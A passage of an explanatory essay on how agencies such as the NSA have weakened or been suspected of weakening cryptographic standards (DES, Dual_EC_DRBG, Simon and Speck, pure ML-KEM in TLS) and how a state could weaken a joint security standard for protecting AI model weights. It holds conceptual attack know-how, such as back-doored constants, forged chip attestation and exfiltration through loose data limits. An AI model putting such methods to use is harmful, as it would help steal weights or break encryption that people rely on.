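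An agency would have good reason to behave this way, because it can estimate the cost of computing and keep a number secret, but it can't predict when a mathematician elsewhere will discover an attack. It still overestimated how long the cost of computing would keep others out. In 1998 a non-profit group could afford to search for a DES key, and by 2015 breaking an export-grade RSA key cost less than a cheap phone.

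There are too few cases to be confident about the pattern, and they are not a random sample because they include only weaknesses that someone discovered or leaked. The NSA may also have corrected SHA-0 because it had little use for forged signatures. It is unclear how linear cryptanalysis fits, since the NSA may have missed that attack on DES or may have known about it and left the weakness alone.

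DES is the strongest evidence for this pattern because the NSA worked on both the S-boxes and the key, and Thomas Johnson's internal history records the agency's aims. No comparable document is public for the other standards, so outsiders have to infer from the algorithms and officials' behavior whether those standards fit the pattern.

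## Which safeguards keep an agency from secretly weakening a standard?

No safeguard tried so far rules out a hidden weakness, but some make one much harder to plant. Generating the constants by a public procedure would have prevented the Dual_EC_DRBG back door. In an open contest, rival designers attack each other's work before anyone adopts it. NIST promised in 2016 to say which of its algorithms the NSA designed. In 2018 an ISO working group rejected two NSA ciphers because the agency would not explain them. Products can also combine two independent algorithms, so the data stays safe if either one is sound. Since 2025 the IETF, which writes the TLS standard for web connections, has been arguing over whether to let software use only one.

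### Open contests

NIST chose a replacement for DES in almost the opposite way from how NBS had chosen DES in the 1970s. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to submit ciphers with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits and to publish the reasons for their designs. Fifteen ciphers qualified in 1998, and their designers and other researchers spent two years trying to break them. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, from five finalists, and it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). At the speed of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine, finding a 128-bit key would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ years on average.

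Contests work because every team has a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' ciphers, and breaking one builds a cryptographer's reputation. An agency that entered a cipher with a planted weakness would have to hide it from all the other teams. If the agency only advised NIST, it would struggle to change a design whose creators had published a reason for each part. According to NIST's 2016 rules for developing standards, the NSA later approved a selection of NIST's algorithms, including AES, for information up to Top Secret. That is reassuring, though the NSA's director had once approved DES for some classified traffic too.

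A standards body can still change an algorithm after it wins a public contest. In 2013 NIST proposed lowering a security parameter of Keccak, the hash function that had won its SHA-3 contest the year before, to make it faster. Keccak's designers defended the change, but the proposal became public around the time of the Snowden reports, and NIST returned to the original values after protests.

A weak design can also last a long time in a contest. Since 2016, NIST has been choosing algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, and one candidate, SIKE, stayed in the running for more than four years. In July 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

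NIST calls contests "very time and resource intensive" and develops most of its standards in other ways. Dual_EC_DRBG never went through a contest, which would probably have eliminated it early because it was slow and its output was biased.

### Constants from a public procedure

The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG depended on one unexplained constant, the point Q. Designers can remove the suspicion by deriving Q from a phrase that everyone can read. On the small example curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, the procedure could go like this:

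1. Publish a phrase and hash it, which turns it into a number that looks random. Divide by 17 and use the remainder as the x-coordinate.
2. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, add a 1 to the end of the phrase and hash it again, then a 2, and so on.
3. Two points will share the x-coordinate. Take the one with the smaller y.

Suppose the first hash gives 4. No point has that x-coordinate, so the designers hash again and get 9. Two points have x-coordinate 9, (9, 1) and (9, 16), and the designers use (9, 1) as Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same point.

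A number d that links this Q to P still exists. Here it is 7, which a reader can work out from the table of multiples because the curve has only 19 points. On the real curve, P-256, nobody can feasibly work out d, not even the person who wrote the phrase. A designer who wanted to know d would have to start with a secret number, compute Q from it, and then find a phrase whose hash gives that Q. Even with 10¹⁸ such points prepared and 10¹⁸ phrases tried, the chance of a match would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Generating Q from a hashed phrase is essentially the method that the NSA had told Don Johnson not to discuss, and it would have left the agency with no back door.

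Deriving the constant Q from a published phrase doesn't protect a product if somebody replaces Q later. Had Juniper's original Q come from such a phrase, its customers could have spotted the intruder's replacement, but only if one of them had extracted the number from the software and checked it.

Trying many phrases doesn't help with d, because the designer knows no more about one hashed Q than about another. It does help if some constants are weak for a reason that only the designer knows. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) describes this risk for the constants that define an elliptic curve. The attacker knows a secret attack on a small fraction of curves, generates curves from phrase after phrase until one is weak, and publishes only that phrase. Anyone who repeats the published calculation will find it correct. If the attack works on one curve in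 a million, a million tries give a 63% chance of finding a weak curve, and three million give 95%.

A designer who wants to weaken a standard can choose among many innocent-looking ways to generate its constants. The designer can start from the digits of π or e, use one hash function or another, and begin counting at 0 or 1. Twenty such choices with two options each give more than a million procedures, all easy to defend. Bernstein and colleagues describe the attacker's task as "figuring out what the public can be fooled into accepting". They calculate that the criteria behind Brainpool, a European family of elliptic curves, plausibly left enough freedom to target a weakness found in one curve in a million.

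This is a warning about the method, not evidence that anyone rigged a curve. It depends on a class of weak curves that the public doesn't know about. Designers can also reduce their freedom to choose by committing to the whole procedure first and then using a number that nobody controls, such as a later lottery result.

### NIST after the scandal

NIST acted quickly once the press reported on Dual_EC_DRBG, but that was six years after Shumow and Ferguson showed the attack. In September 2013 it issued a bulletin that "strongly recommends" against using the generator. It published a draft standard without the generator in April 2014 and the final version in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun. In its press release, NIST said only that the algorithm had caused controversy because of concerns that it might contain a weakness.

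NIST also reviewed how it writes standards. It asked the public for comments in 2014 and again in 2015, and its director asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology for the outside review in which Felten, Rivest and Preneel took part. The new rules followed in March 2016. Several of them match things that had gone wrong:

| Rule of 2016 | What happened with Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|
| NIST names any agency whose staff designed an algorithm | NIST listed two of its own employees as authors and put the NSA's co-authors in the acknowledgements |
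| NIST analyses the design, including any constants | NIST printed Q without explaining it, and had no expert in elliptic curves |
| NIST publishes and answers all comments on a draft | NIST left Gjøsteen's paper, which had arrived late, out of its published comments |
| NIST gives public reasons for substantive changes to drafts | NIST had not documented all its decisions |

The rule requiring standards to name their designers would probably have made the most difference for Dual_EC_DRBG. If researchers had seen in 2006 that the NSA designed this slow, biased generator with unexplained constants, they would have had more reason to examine it closely.

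The rules still leave the NSA plenty of access. Its staff may write standards jointly with NIST and submit algorithms, and the two agencies' technical staff meet monthly. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA and forbids NIST to reveal the names of some NSA employees. When someone files a freedom-of-information request about their joint work, both agencies review the documents and may remove parts. The rules also require NIST to analyse constants, but not that the constants come from a public procedure.

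NIST promises not to "knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties". That promise wouldn't have helped much in 2006, when its staff did not understand the part of the standard that mattered. NIST's commitment to keep its own cryptographic expertise, which the rules call essential, is more useful, but it depends on the agency's budget.

Tanja Lange, who worked on the Dual_EC_DRBG studies with Bernstein, objected in *Comments on NISTIR 7977* that a draft of the rules praised the NSA's expertise instead of examining what had gone wrong. The final rules still credit the NSA, accurately, with "significant expertise in cryptography". Lange also admitted that when the controversy went quiet after 2007, she mistakenly assumed the problem had been dealt with. A process that relies on outsiders to report problems needs some way to find out whether they have stopped looking.

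### ISO and the NSA's ciphers

ISO had accepted Dual_EC_DRBG from the United States with little resistance. It was much less trusting of Simon and Speck, the ciphers for small devices that the NSA published in 2013. In October 2014 an ISO working group took up a proposal to add them to its standard for such ciphers. Four countries answered the first call for views. Russia and the United States supported the proposal, and Germany and Norway opposed it. Two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors, which made them responsible for resolving objections to their own work.

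Cipher designers normally publish the attacks they tried and their reasons for thinking the cipher secure. The NSA had not done this for its ciphers. Participants who opposed them recall that one of the editors said publishing this analysis was not the designers' job. They also recall that when Dual_EC_DRBG came up, Debby Wallner, the NSA employee listed as the contact for that contribution, answered that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

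Much of the technical argument was about the security margin, the share of a cipher's rounds that the best attack does not reach. The NSA finally published an explanation in June 2017, putting the margins at about 30% on average and above 25% in every version. ISO experts combined figures from the same document and calculated margins of 12.5% to 27.8% for all but one version of Simon, and no more than 18.2% for any version of Speck. The NSA then halved its estimate of one effect that helps attackers of Simon. It said critics had mistaken a very cautious upper limit for an exact figure, and that the cipher would be secure either way.

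Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, objected, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you," according to a page from East Carolina University. He thought the Russians and Chinese were much more cooperative in answering concerns. Neal Ziring of the NSA responded that the ciphers had "solid security", and that the agency had analysed them for several years and academics around the world had studied them since 2014.

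An ISO proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the countries that vote for or against it. In early 2017, the proposal fell just short, with 15 countries in favor, 8 against (65% approval) and 26 abstaining. The editors dropped the versions with blocks shorter than 128 bits, and the next ballot narrowly met the threshold, 15 to 7. The opponents still objected to the missing explanations, so the group held a third ballot, which failed 14 to 8. In April 2018, 8 of the 16 countries at the working group's meeting voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained.

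The group stressed that its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security, and nobody had broken the full versions. The NSA may have had a good reason to stay silent, as it had with the DES S-boxes, so ISO may have rejected two sound ciphers. That risk was acceptable because the standard already contained other ciphers for small devices, while adopting one with a hidden weakness would have been hard to undo.

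The rejection covered only one standard. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018, seven months later, ISO published two standards that use the ciphers in radio tags for identifying goods. A different committee had handled them. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. The votes also show that few countries check the ciphers themselves, because many national bodies lack the expertise and either abstain or approve by default.

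### Two algorithms at once

Combining algorithms limits the damage when one of them turns out to be weak. The IETF applied this idea to the threat of quantum computers by combining elliptic curves with ML-KEM. Most web connections use elliptic curves to agree on a key, but a large quantum computer would break them, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now to decrypt later. ML-KEM, which came out of NIST's contest and became a US standard in August 2024, should withstand quantum computers. It relies on search problems that seem to be very hard in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. However, cryptographers have studied lattice schemes for less time than elliptic curves.

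In a hybrid, the browser and the server run both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, and make the session's keys from the two shared secrets. An eavesdropper who can compute the ML-KEM secret still has to find the elliptic-curve one, and one with a quantum computer still has to break ML-KEM. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) defines three such combinations. The IETF published it as a proposed standard, RFC 10024, in August 2026. The IESG (Internet Engineering Steering Group), which approves IETF documents, said the main controversy had been over which combinations to recommend. Browsers began using hybrids before the standard was published. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that 52% of Firefox's connections already have post-quantum protection.

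Hybrids don't help if both halves depend on the same faulty part. The two algorithms usually take their random numbers from one generator, so an attacker who held d for a server running Dual_EC_DRBG could predict both secrets. ML-KEM makes that attack a little easier. The server picks 32 random bytes and encrypts them for the browser, so anyone who connected to such a server could decrypt 32 bytes of the generator's raw output, enough to find its state. Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, hashed these bytes first to prevent this. NIST removed the step, reasoning that its standard already requires an approved random-number generator, but Dual_EC_DRBG was itself approved until 2015.

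### The dispute over ML-KEM alone

A separate IETF draft describes how to use ML-KEM in TLS without elliptic curves. One of the main reasons companies want this is CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems. The list requires ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, at every classification level, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, and new equipment for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

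Daniel Bernstein, one of the researchers behind the Dual_EC_DRBG studies, has fought the draft since the IETF's TLS working group adopted it in April 2025. He has written a series of posts about it, most recently cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). In the subtitle of the first, he asks whether an attacker can "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography". On this view, an agency can weaken a standard without planting a flaw. It writes purchasing rules that call for a weaker option, and vendors then ask the standards body for that option. Juniper reportedly added Dual_EC_DRBG because of such a rule.

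Other opponents focus on what users would lose. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi argued that the draft gives up protection against the failure of a single algorithm without a stated concrete benefit. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, estimates that a hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. The usual version of ML-KEM has a 1,184-byte public key, so leaving out the extra 32 bytes saves less than 3%.

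Supporters reply that the draft doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dukhovni (2026) pointed out in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that it gives a stable description for people who choose to use ML-KEM alone, without recommending that they do. Apon (2026) wrote that many vendors want the option for specific systems and don't object to hybrids. Standards groups for mobile networks and Wi-Fi also asked for a document they could refer to. The NSA is not campaigning against hybrids, since its TLS advice of December 2026 points readers to RFC 10024.

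The two sides also disagree about how the IETF reached its decision. The organisation works by "rough consensus", which the chairs of a group judge without a formal vote. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, sets out most of the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The working group adopts the draft, and Bernstein begins a series of appeals |
| December 2025 | After a first call for final comments, the chairs find no consensus to publish the draft as it stands |
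| February 2026 | The chairs hold a second call |
| 30 June 2026 | The Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals, denies Bernstein's latest one |
| 19 July 2026 | After a third call, a chair declares rough consensus to publish |
| 30 July 2026 | The IESG asks the whole IETF for comments by 13 August |

The chairs said about seven in ten of the established participants and recognised experts supported publication. When Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography, asked how they had counted, they replied that they would publish no further analysis. Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks publishing the draft is defensible but that the chairs should have explained how they chose the experts. Bernstein had earlier complained that the IETF officials who handled his objections had conflicts of interest and did not step aside. During the second call,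 one participant wrote in *WG Last Call* (2026) that relevant contributors could not take part because the IETF had barred them, and worried that this would discourage others from speaking up.

The latest draft was a compromise. If the IESG approves it, it will be an informational document, and the official registry will not mark ML-KEM alone as recommended, as it does the most widely used hybrid. The draft also includes a new warning about m that cites the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG in TLS. Lange still opposed it in July because she expects readers to treat any IETF document as an endorsement. The export options of the 1990s are a fair precedent for her concern, since they stayed in web software long after anyone had a reason to choose them. Melnikov rated the draft "Ready" in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review* on 12 August 2026. It is unclear whether the IESG has since approved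 it.

Nobody in this dispute has shown that ML-KEM contains a back door, and its designers are academics and company researchers who won an open contest. The lack of a second layer when ML-KEM is used alone is also visible to everyone, so it is at most an open weakness. It would help the NSA only if the agency knew an attack that others don't, and the US government's own classified systems would then be exposed to anyone who found the same attack. The critics still have the stronger argument on overhead, because a second layer adds only 32 bytes and protects against being wrong about ML-KEM. The NSA itself accepts much more overhead when it protects classified data with commercial products, since its guidance calls for two nested encrypted tunnels from different vendors.

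### Attacks that nobody else knows

In October 2017, ISO experts asked the editors of the Simon and Speck project whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. A denial wouldn't have settled much, because nobody outside the agency could have checked it.

Contests, reviews and published explanations test a standard only against attacks that the participants know. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis for at least 16 years before anyone published it. An agency with a secret attack like this could let a vulnerable cipher win a fair contest by saying nothing. Combining two algorithms based on unrelated mathematics protects users best against this, because the agency would need a secret attack on each.

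In late 2026 there was reason to doubt both kinds. On 30 November the US AI company Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM, though a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack fell far short of threatening the current standards. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It said that AI companies' discoveries affected encryption already in use, and that several companies, which it did not name, had given the US government the details, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. The NSA and two other US bodies added that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum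 Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported.

The government had not told Mozilla what the discoveries were. Mozilla's engineers understood that somebody had made a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely used public-key system, and they assumed that well-funded states might now be able to break it. There are good reasons to keep such an attack secret until people have replaced the system. But the agency that knows the details also intercepts foreign communications, and users can't tell how long secrecy will suit it.

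Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommended combining several systems, and Firefox still prefers the hybrid of ML-KEM and elliptic curves. For servers that don't support the hybrid, Mozilla decided to put a larger elliptic curve, P-384, ahead of the two curves it had preferred. It had to decide without knowing which system the attack affects.

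## Where could a state weaken a security standard shared by AI labs in several countries?

A state could most easily weaken a joint standard for AI laboratories by arguing for a level of protection that stops criminals but not intelligence agencies. Rival governments might agree on such a level, because each would like to get access to the other's models and none wants terrorists to have them. A hidden back door in one component would be less useful than the secret number d was in Dual_EC_DRBG, since a laboratory relies on dozens of separate defences. But a state that knew of a gap in the standard could quietly fix it in its own laboratories, which is much harder to do with a cipher that everyone shares. Rival states have not yet written such a standard together. The United States, the European Union and China each have their own documents, and the official descriptions of the AI dialogue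 that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 don't mention the theft of models.

### Why states want model weights

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the answers are good. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the weights of a leading model represent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labour. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending and needs only enough hardware to run the model. The developer can't withdraw the copy, and the thief can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in.

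The file runs to terabytes, which helps the defenders because that much data is hard to send out of a building unnoticed.

Governments have begun to treat some models as weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how people in industry and government saw Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. A state has reason to keep such a model out of foreign hands, and also to want a rival's weights. An agency that holds them can run the model, find out what it can do, look for its faults and pass useful ideas to its own developers. The NSA has long faced the same conflict between protecting communications and intercepting them. This applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private. Many developers, including several in China, publish their weights, so no one needs to steal them.

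### Who writes the standards now

Most current work starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could manage each, and defined five security levels, or SLs, by the strongest attacker a laboratory should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
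| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The report recommended measures for each level but was not a standard. Others have since tried to turn the upper levels into requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest level, in May 2026. It defines the attackers at that level as having, among other things, "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

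Under that definition, university researchers can't say whether a laboratory would stop attacks years ahead of anything they know, so the drafters need help from people who have seen such attacks. NBS would have recognised this problem in 1973. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists national security leaders among more than 50 participants, along with decision-makers from AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data centre operators. A profile of one author by MATS, a research training programme, puts the number of specialists above 100 and includes the US intelligence community. There is no sign that any of them tried to weaken the draft. The national security specialists are probably needed, as the NSA was for DES, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking their advice.

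The US government is writing its own guidance on AI data centre security. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) drafted recommendations for NIST in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. Tomlinson works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for NIST's workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, an SL5 "overlay" (NIST's term for a set of controls adapted to a special purpose) and a CAISI framework. IAPS had earlier found no security standard specifically for AI data centres, so much of this work is new.

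In April 2024, the NSA published advice on deploying AI systems securely, including steps for protecting model weights. Its partners were two other US agencies and the cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, each of which is part of its country's signals intelligence agency. Several states already write AI security guidance together, but they are close allies that share intelligence.

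The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. Signatories must state which attackers their defences should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they expect, so each company judges for itself whether to prepare for foreign intelligence agencies. An earlier draft set the SL3 security level as the minimum. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued national requirements for generative AI services in 2025. They deal mostly with training data and what a model may tell its users, and much less with theft.

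Two obvious places for rivals to write a joint standard would be ISO, where American, Russian and Chinese delegations already vote on ciphers, and a new body set up by treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked about AI since 2023 but have made little progress on security. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to export controls, attendees told the Los Angeles Times. That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

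In May 2026, while in Beijing with President Trump, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Taken literally, this is a joint aim to secure model weights, but it names only attackers that both governments fear.

The September announcement was vaguer. Both official versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither quoted passage mentions model weights, theft or laboratory security. In November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed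 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's description of an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent "security risks associated with AI". That phrase may not refer to theft, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

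A joint standard seems unlikely soon. Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

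### The strength of the standard

If such a standard comes, an agency could try the same four routes as before: strength, built-in components, testing rules and purchasing. The most important choice about strength is which security level the standard requires. A standard written to SL3 would protect labs from criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not from a determined intelligence agency. The 56-bit DES key similarly protected against weaker attackers but not against a well-funded agency. A state could give good reasons for choosing SL3, because SL4 and SL5 cost more and slow researchers down.

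A state could also lower the strength through a number deep in the text. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard limits how much data may leave the machines that store the weights, and that a model's weights take up one terabyte. An intruder who stays hidden and uses the whole allowance needs this long to copy them:

| Daily limit | Full copy | Copy compressed to a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
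| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 25 days |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 250 days |

A state with a secret way to compress model weights could know that a shared limit on data leaving a lab was too loose. Suppose a model loses most of its value to a thief after a year, and the limit is one gigabyte a day because copying the weights at that rate would take longer than a year. If the state could compress the weights fourfold with little loss of quality, it could copy them in a quarter of the time, while the model was still valuable. Everyone could read the limit, as everyone could count the bits in a DES key, but only that state would know it was too weak.

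A state could also weaken the standard through its exceptions. A popular service that sends a billion answers a day, each about 4,000 bytes long, sends four terabytes of text, four times the size of the weights in this example. Any limit on outgoing data would have to exempt customer traffic, and a state that wanted a way to get weights out could ask for a broadly worded exemption.

### Shared components

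The closest equivalent to d in a laboratory is probably the secret key of a chip manufacturer. Many designs for protecting weights rely on attestation, in which a chip proves to another computer what software it is running. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and uses its own signing key to certify that the chip is genuine.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a digest of the software and signs it.
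3. The laboratory's key server checks both signatures and compares the digest with that of the approved software.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Anyone who has the manufacturer's signing key can certify a fake chip, which can then report the approved digest while running something else. The key server will then release the decryption key to the chip. As with d in Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders can't tell who holds the secret by studying the design. A state might get the signing key by theft, or by legal demand if the manufacturer is in its territory. Few companies make the chips that the largest laboratories use. Engineers are working on part of this problem. One talk on the NIST agenda covered attestation involving several parties, though the agenda gives no details.

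A security standard for AI labs would also rely on existing cryptographic standards. A back door in an approved random-number generator could let an attacker work out the key that encrypts a model's stored weights, though the attacker would still have to steal the encrypted file.

### Tests and purchases

Testing rules could favour one product. If the standard required monitoring software with administrator access to every machine, and the test required reports in a format that only one vendor's software produces, laboratories in every country would install that software. Anyone who could tamper with its updates could then enter all the laboratories. The intruder who changed the Q value in Juniper's code spread the change through official updates in much the same way. Inspection reports are also a risk because they list the weaknesses each laboratory still has to fix, and an agency that can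 read them can find those weaknesses without changing the standard.

A government that buys AI services for its ministries, or gives data centres cheap power or land, could also require a particular module for remote maintenance in return. Using the module everywhere would cost a company less than running two systems, and the module might then enter the standard because it was already common. Juniper reportedly adopted Dual_EC_DRBG because of a condition of this kind.

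Public money and advice can also improve security. IFP, a US think tank, proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in which NSA bodies would help audit software. Those auditors might find flaws that nobody else would, as the NSA did in SHA-0. They would also decide whether to report each flaw they found.

### Why a laboratory is not a cipher

These comparisons are limited because a lab standard consists mostly of practices. It has to cover who may enter a building, who may copy a file, how staff are vetted and where the weights are kept. A state could exploit weak practices without a secret constant. For example, *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own computers and laptops.

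One hidden weakness is therefore less useful to a thief. If he has to get into the network, reach the weights, obtain the decryption key and send the file out, with a one-in-five chance at each step, his overall chance is one in 625. A back door that makes one step certain raises it to one in 125. That is a real gain, but the holder of d could go from no chance to near certainty against a suitable product. An eavesdropper with d only had to listen, whereas a thief has to break in and move a huge file, and someone may notice either.

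Leaving a rule out of a standard can help a thief as much as a hidden weakness, because he needs only one of 38 routes to a model's weights. Dropping a rule looks like ordinary drafting, especially when several governments are trying to agree on a shorter text. A standard for weights also leaves some secrets uncovered. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal the methods behind a model, and lists 44 ways to steal those methods.

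Uneven enforcement is a larger risk than a weakness in any single clause. Two countries could adopt identical rules for checking outgoing traffic, but one government's inspectors might ask for the logs while the other's accept a signed letter. A laboratory can test a cipher by running test messages and comparing the results, but no test that simple shows whether staff follow a rule every day. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the new incident channel would first need domestic systems in both countries requiring companies to report serious incidents. A government might neglect inspections simply to let its companies move faster. Its rival would gain from the lax security and so have little reason to complain.

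### Closing a gap at home

A state that knows of a gap in a joint standard can tell its own laboratories and leave the others exposed, because a laboratory can put an extra lock on its server room and still work with everyone else. This was harder with a weak cipher, since a bank that quietly replaced it could no longer exchange messages with other banks.

This makes deliberate weakening more tempting. If the state's own labs have already fixed the weakness in their systems, a rival that finds it can do them almost no harm. The weakness can therefore benefit the state however soon others discover it, and it matters less whether the state is the only one able to exploit it ("nobody but us").

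Secrecy would be hard to keep. Most leading American laboratories are private companies, and the government would have to explain the problem to engineers who change jobs and talk to suppliers. Foreign suppliers might notice if every laboratory in one country suddenly bought the same extra equipment. But a state would have only a handful of laboratories to warn, whereas thousands of banks and firms used DES.

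### Would rivals want weak rules?

The pessimistic view is that each state gains from a standard its own agency can get past, so the delegations would compete to leave gaps. The optimistic view is that all governments lose if terrorists or criminals obtain a dangerous model's weights, so they share an interest in strong rules. Both views can be right, because the first concerns state attackers and the second concerns non-state ones. The shared interest would extend to roughly SL3, with competition above it. Bessent's phrase "non-state actors" describes almost exactly the attackers that a standard at that level would address.

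A standard at that level might not keep criminals out for long. IFP warns in its proposal that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, skills that only states have now will spread, much as cheaper computers let a non-profit group search for a DES key. What a state does with stolen weights also matters, because others may steal them from it, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's EternalBlue.

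A country with the best models also loses more when labs everywhere are easy to break into, and gains less from reading other countries' weights. Bessent said in May that the Americans could hold the talks "because we are in the lead", and Avcioglu also reports that Bessent doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. On that reasoning, the United States should want a strict standard and China a looser one, at least while the gap lasts.

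China could have other reasons to suspect a strict American proposal. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". Bessent's plan to put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world", reported in AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, is unlikely to have reassured them. China could also point to how Dual_EC_DRBG entered an ISO standard.

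### Does mutual penetrability keep the peace?

There is also an argument that states should be able to get into each other's laboratories. It follows from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect that a state that built a far more capable AI than its rivals would either dominate them or lose control of it, endangering them in both cases. To prevent this, the rivals would sabotage the project, for example by corrupting the AI's training through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, by damaging its data centre. If every state expects this, none will bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

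Rivals can only deter a project in this way if they can find out about it and reach it. A joint standard at SL5 would make both harder, so the argument implies that labs should be secure against terrorists but not fully secure against other major powers. That would give a state a respectable reason to oppose the strictest rules.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) challenges the first condition, arguing that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM paper suggests. Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) replies that the bid for total dominance is the coercive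 act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. Mazarr later proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Even if MAIM is right, it is a poor argument for a hidden weakness. A rival's access to a government's laboratories can deter that government only if it knows about the access, and if the rival reveals it, the laboratories will close the gap. Losing access without explanation could also be dangerous, because the agency couldn't tell whether a laboratory had made a routine repair or begun a secret push for dominance. At most, MAIM supports an open weakness, such as a security level below SL5 that all sides have agreed on. MAIM also doesn't depend entirely on weak computer security, since a rival could attack the large building and large electricity supply that even an SL5 laboratory needs.

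## What rules would protect a joint AI lab standard from the states that write it?

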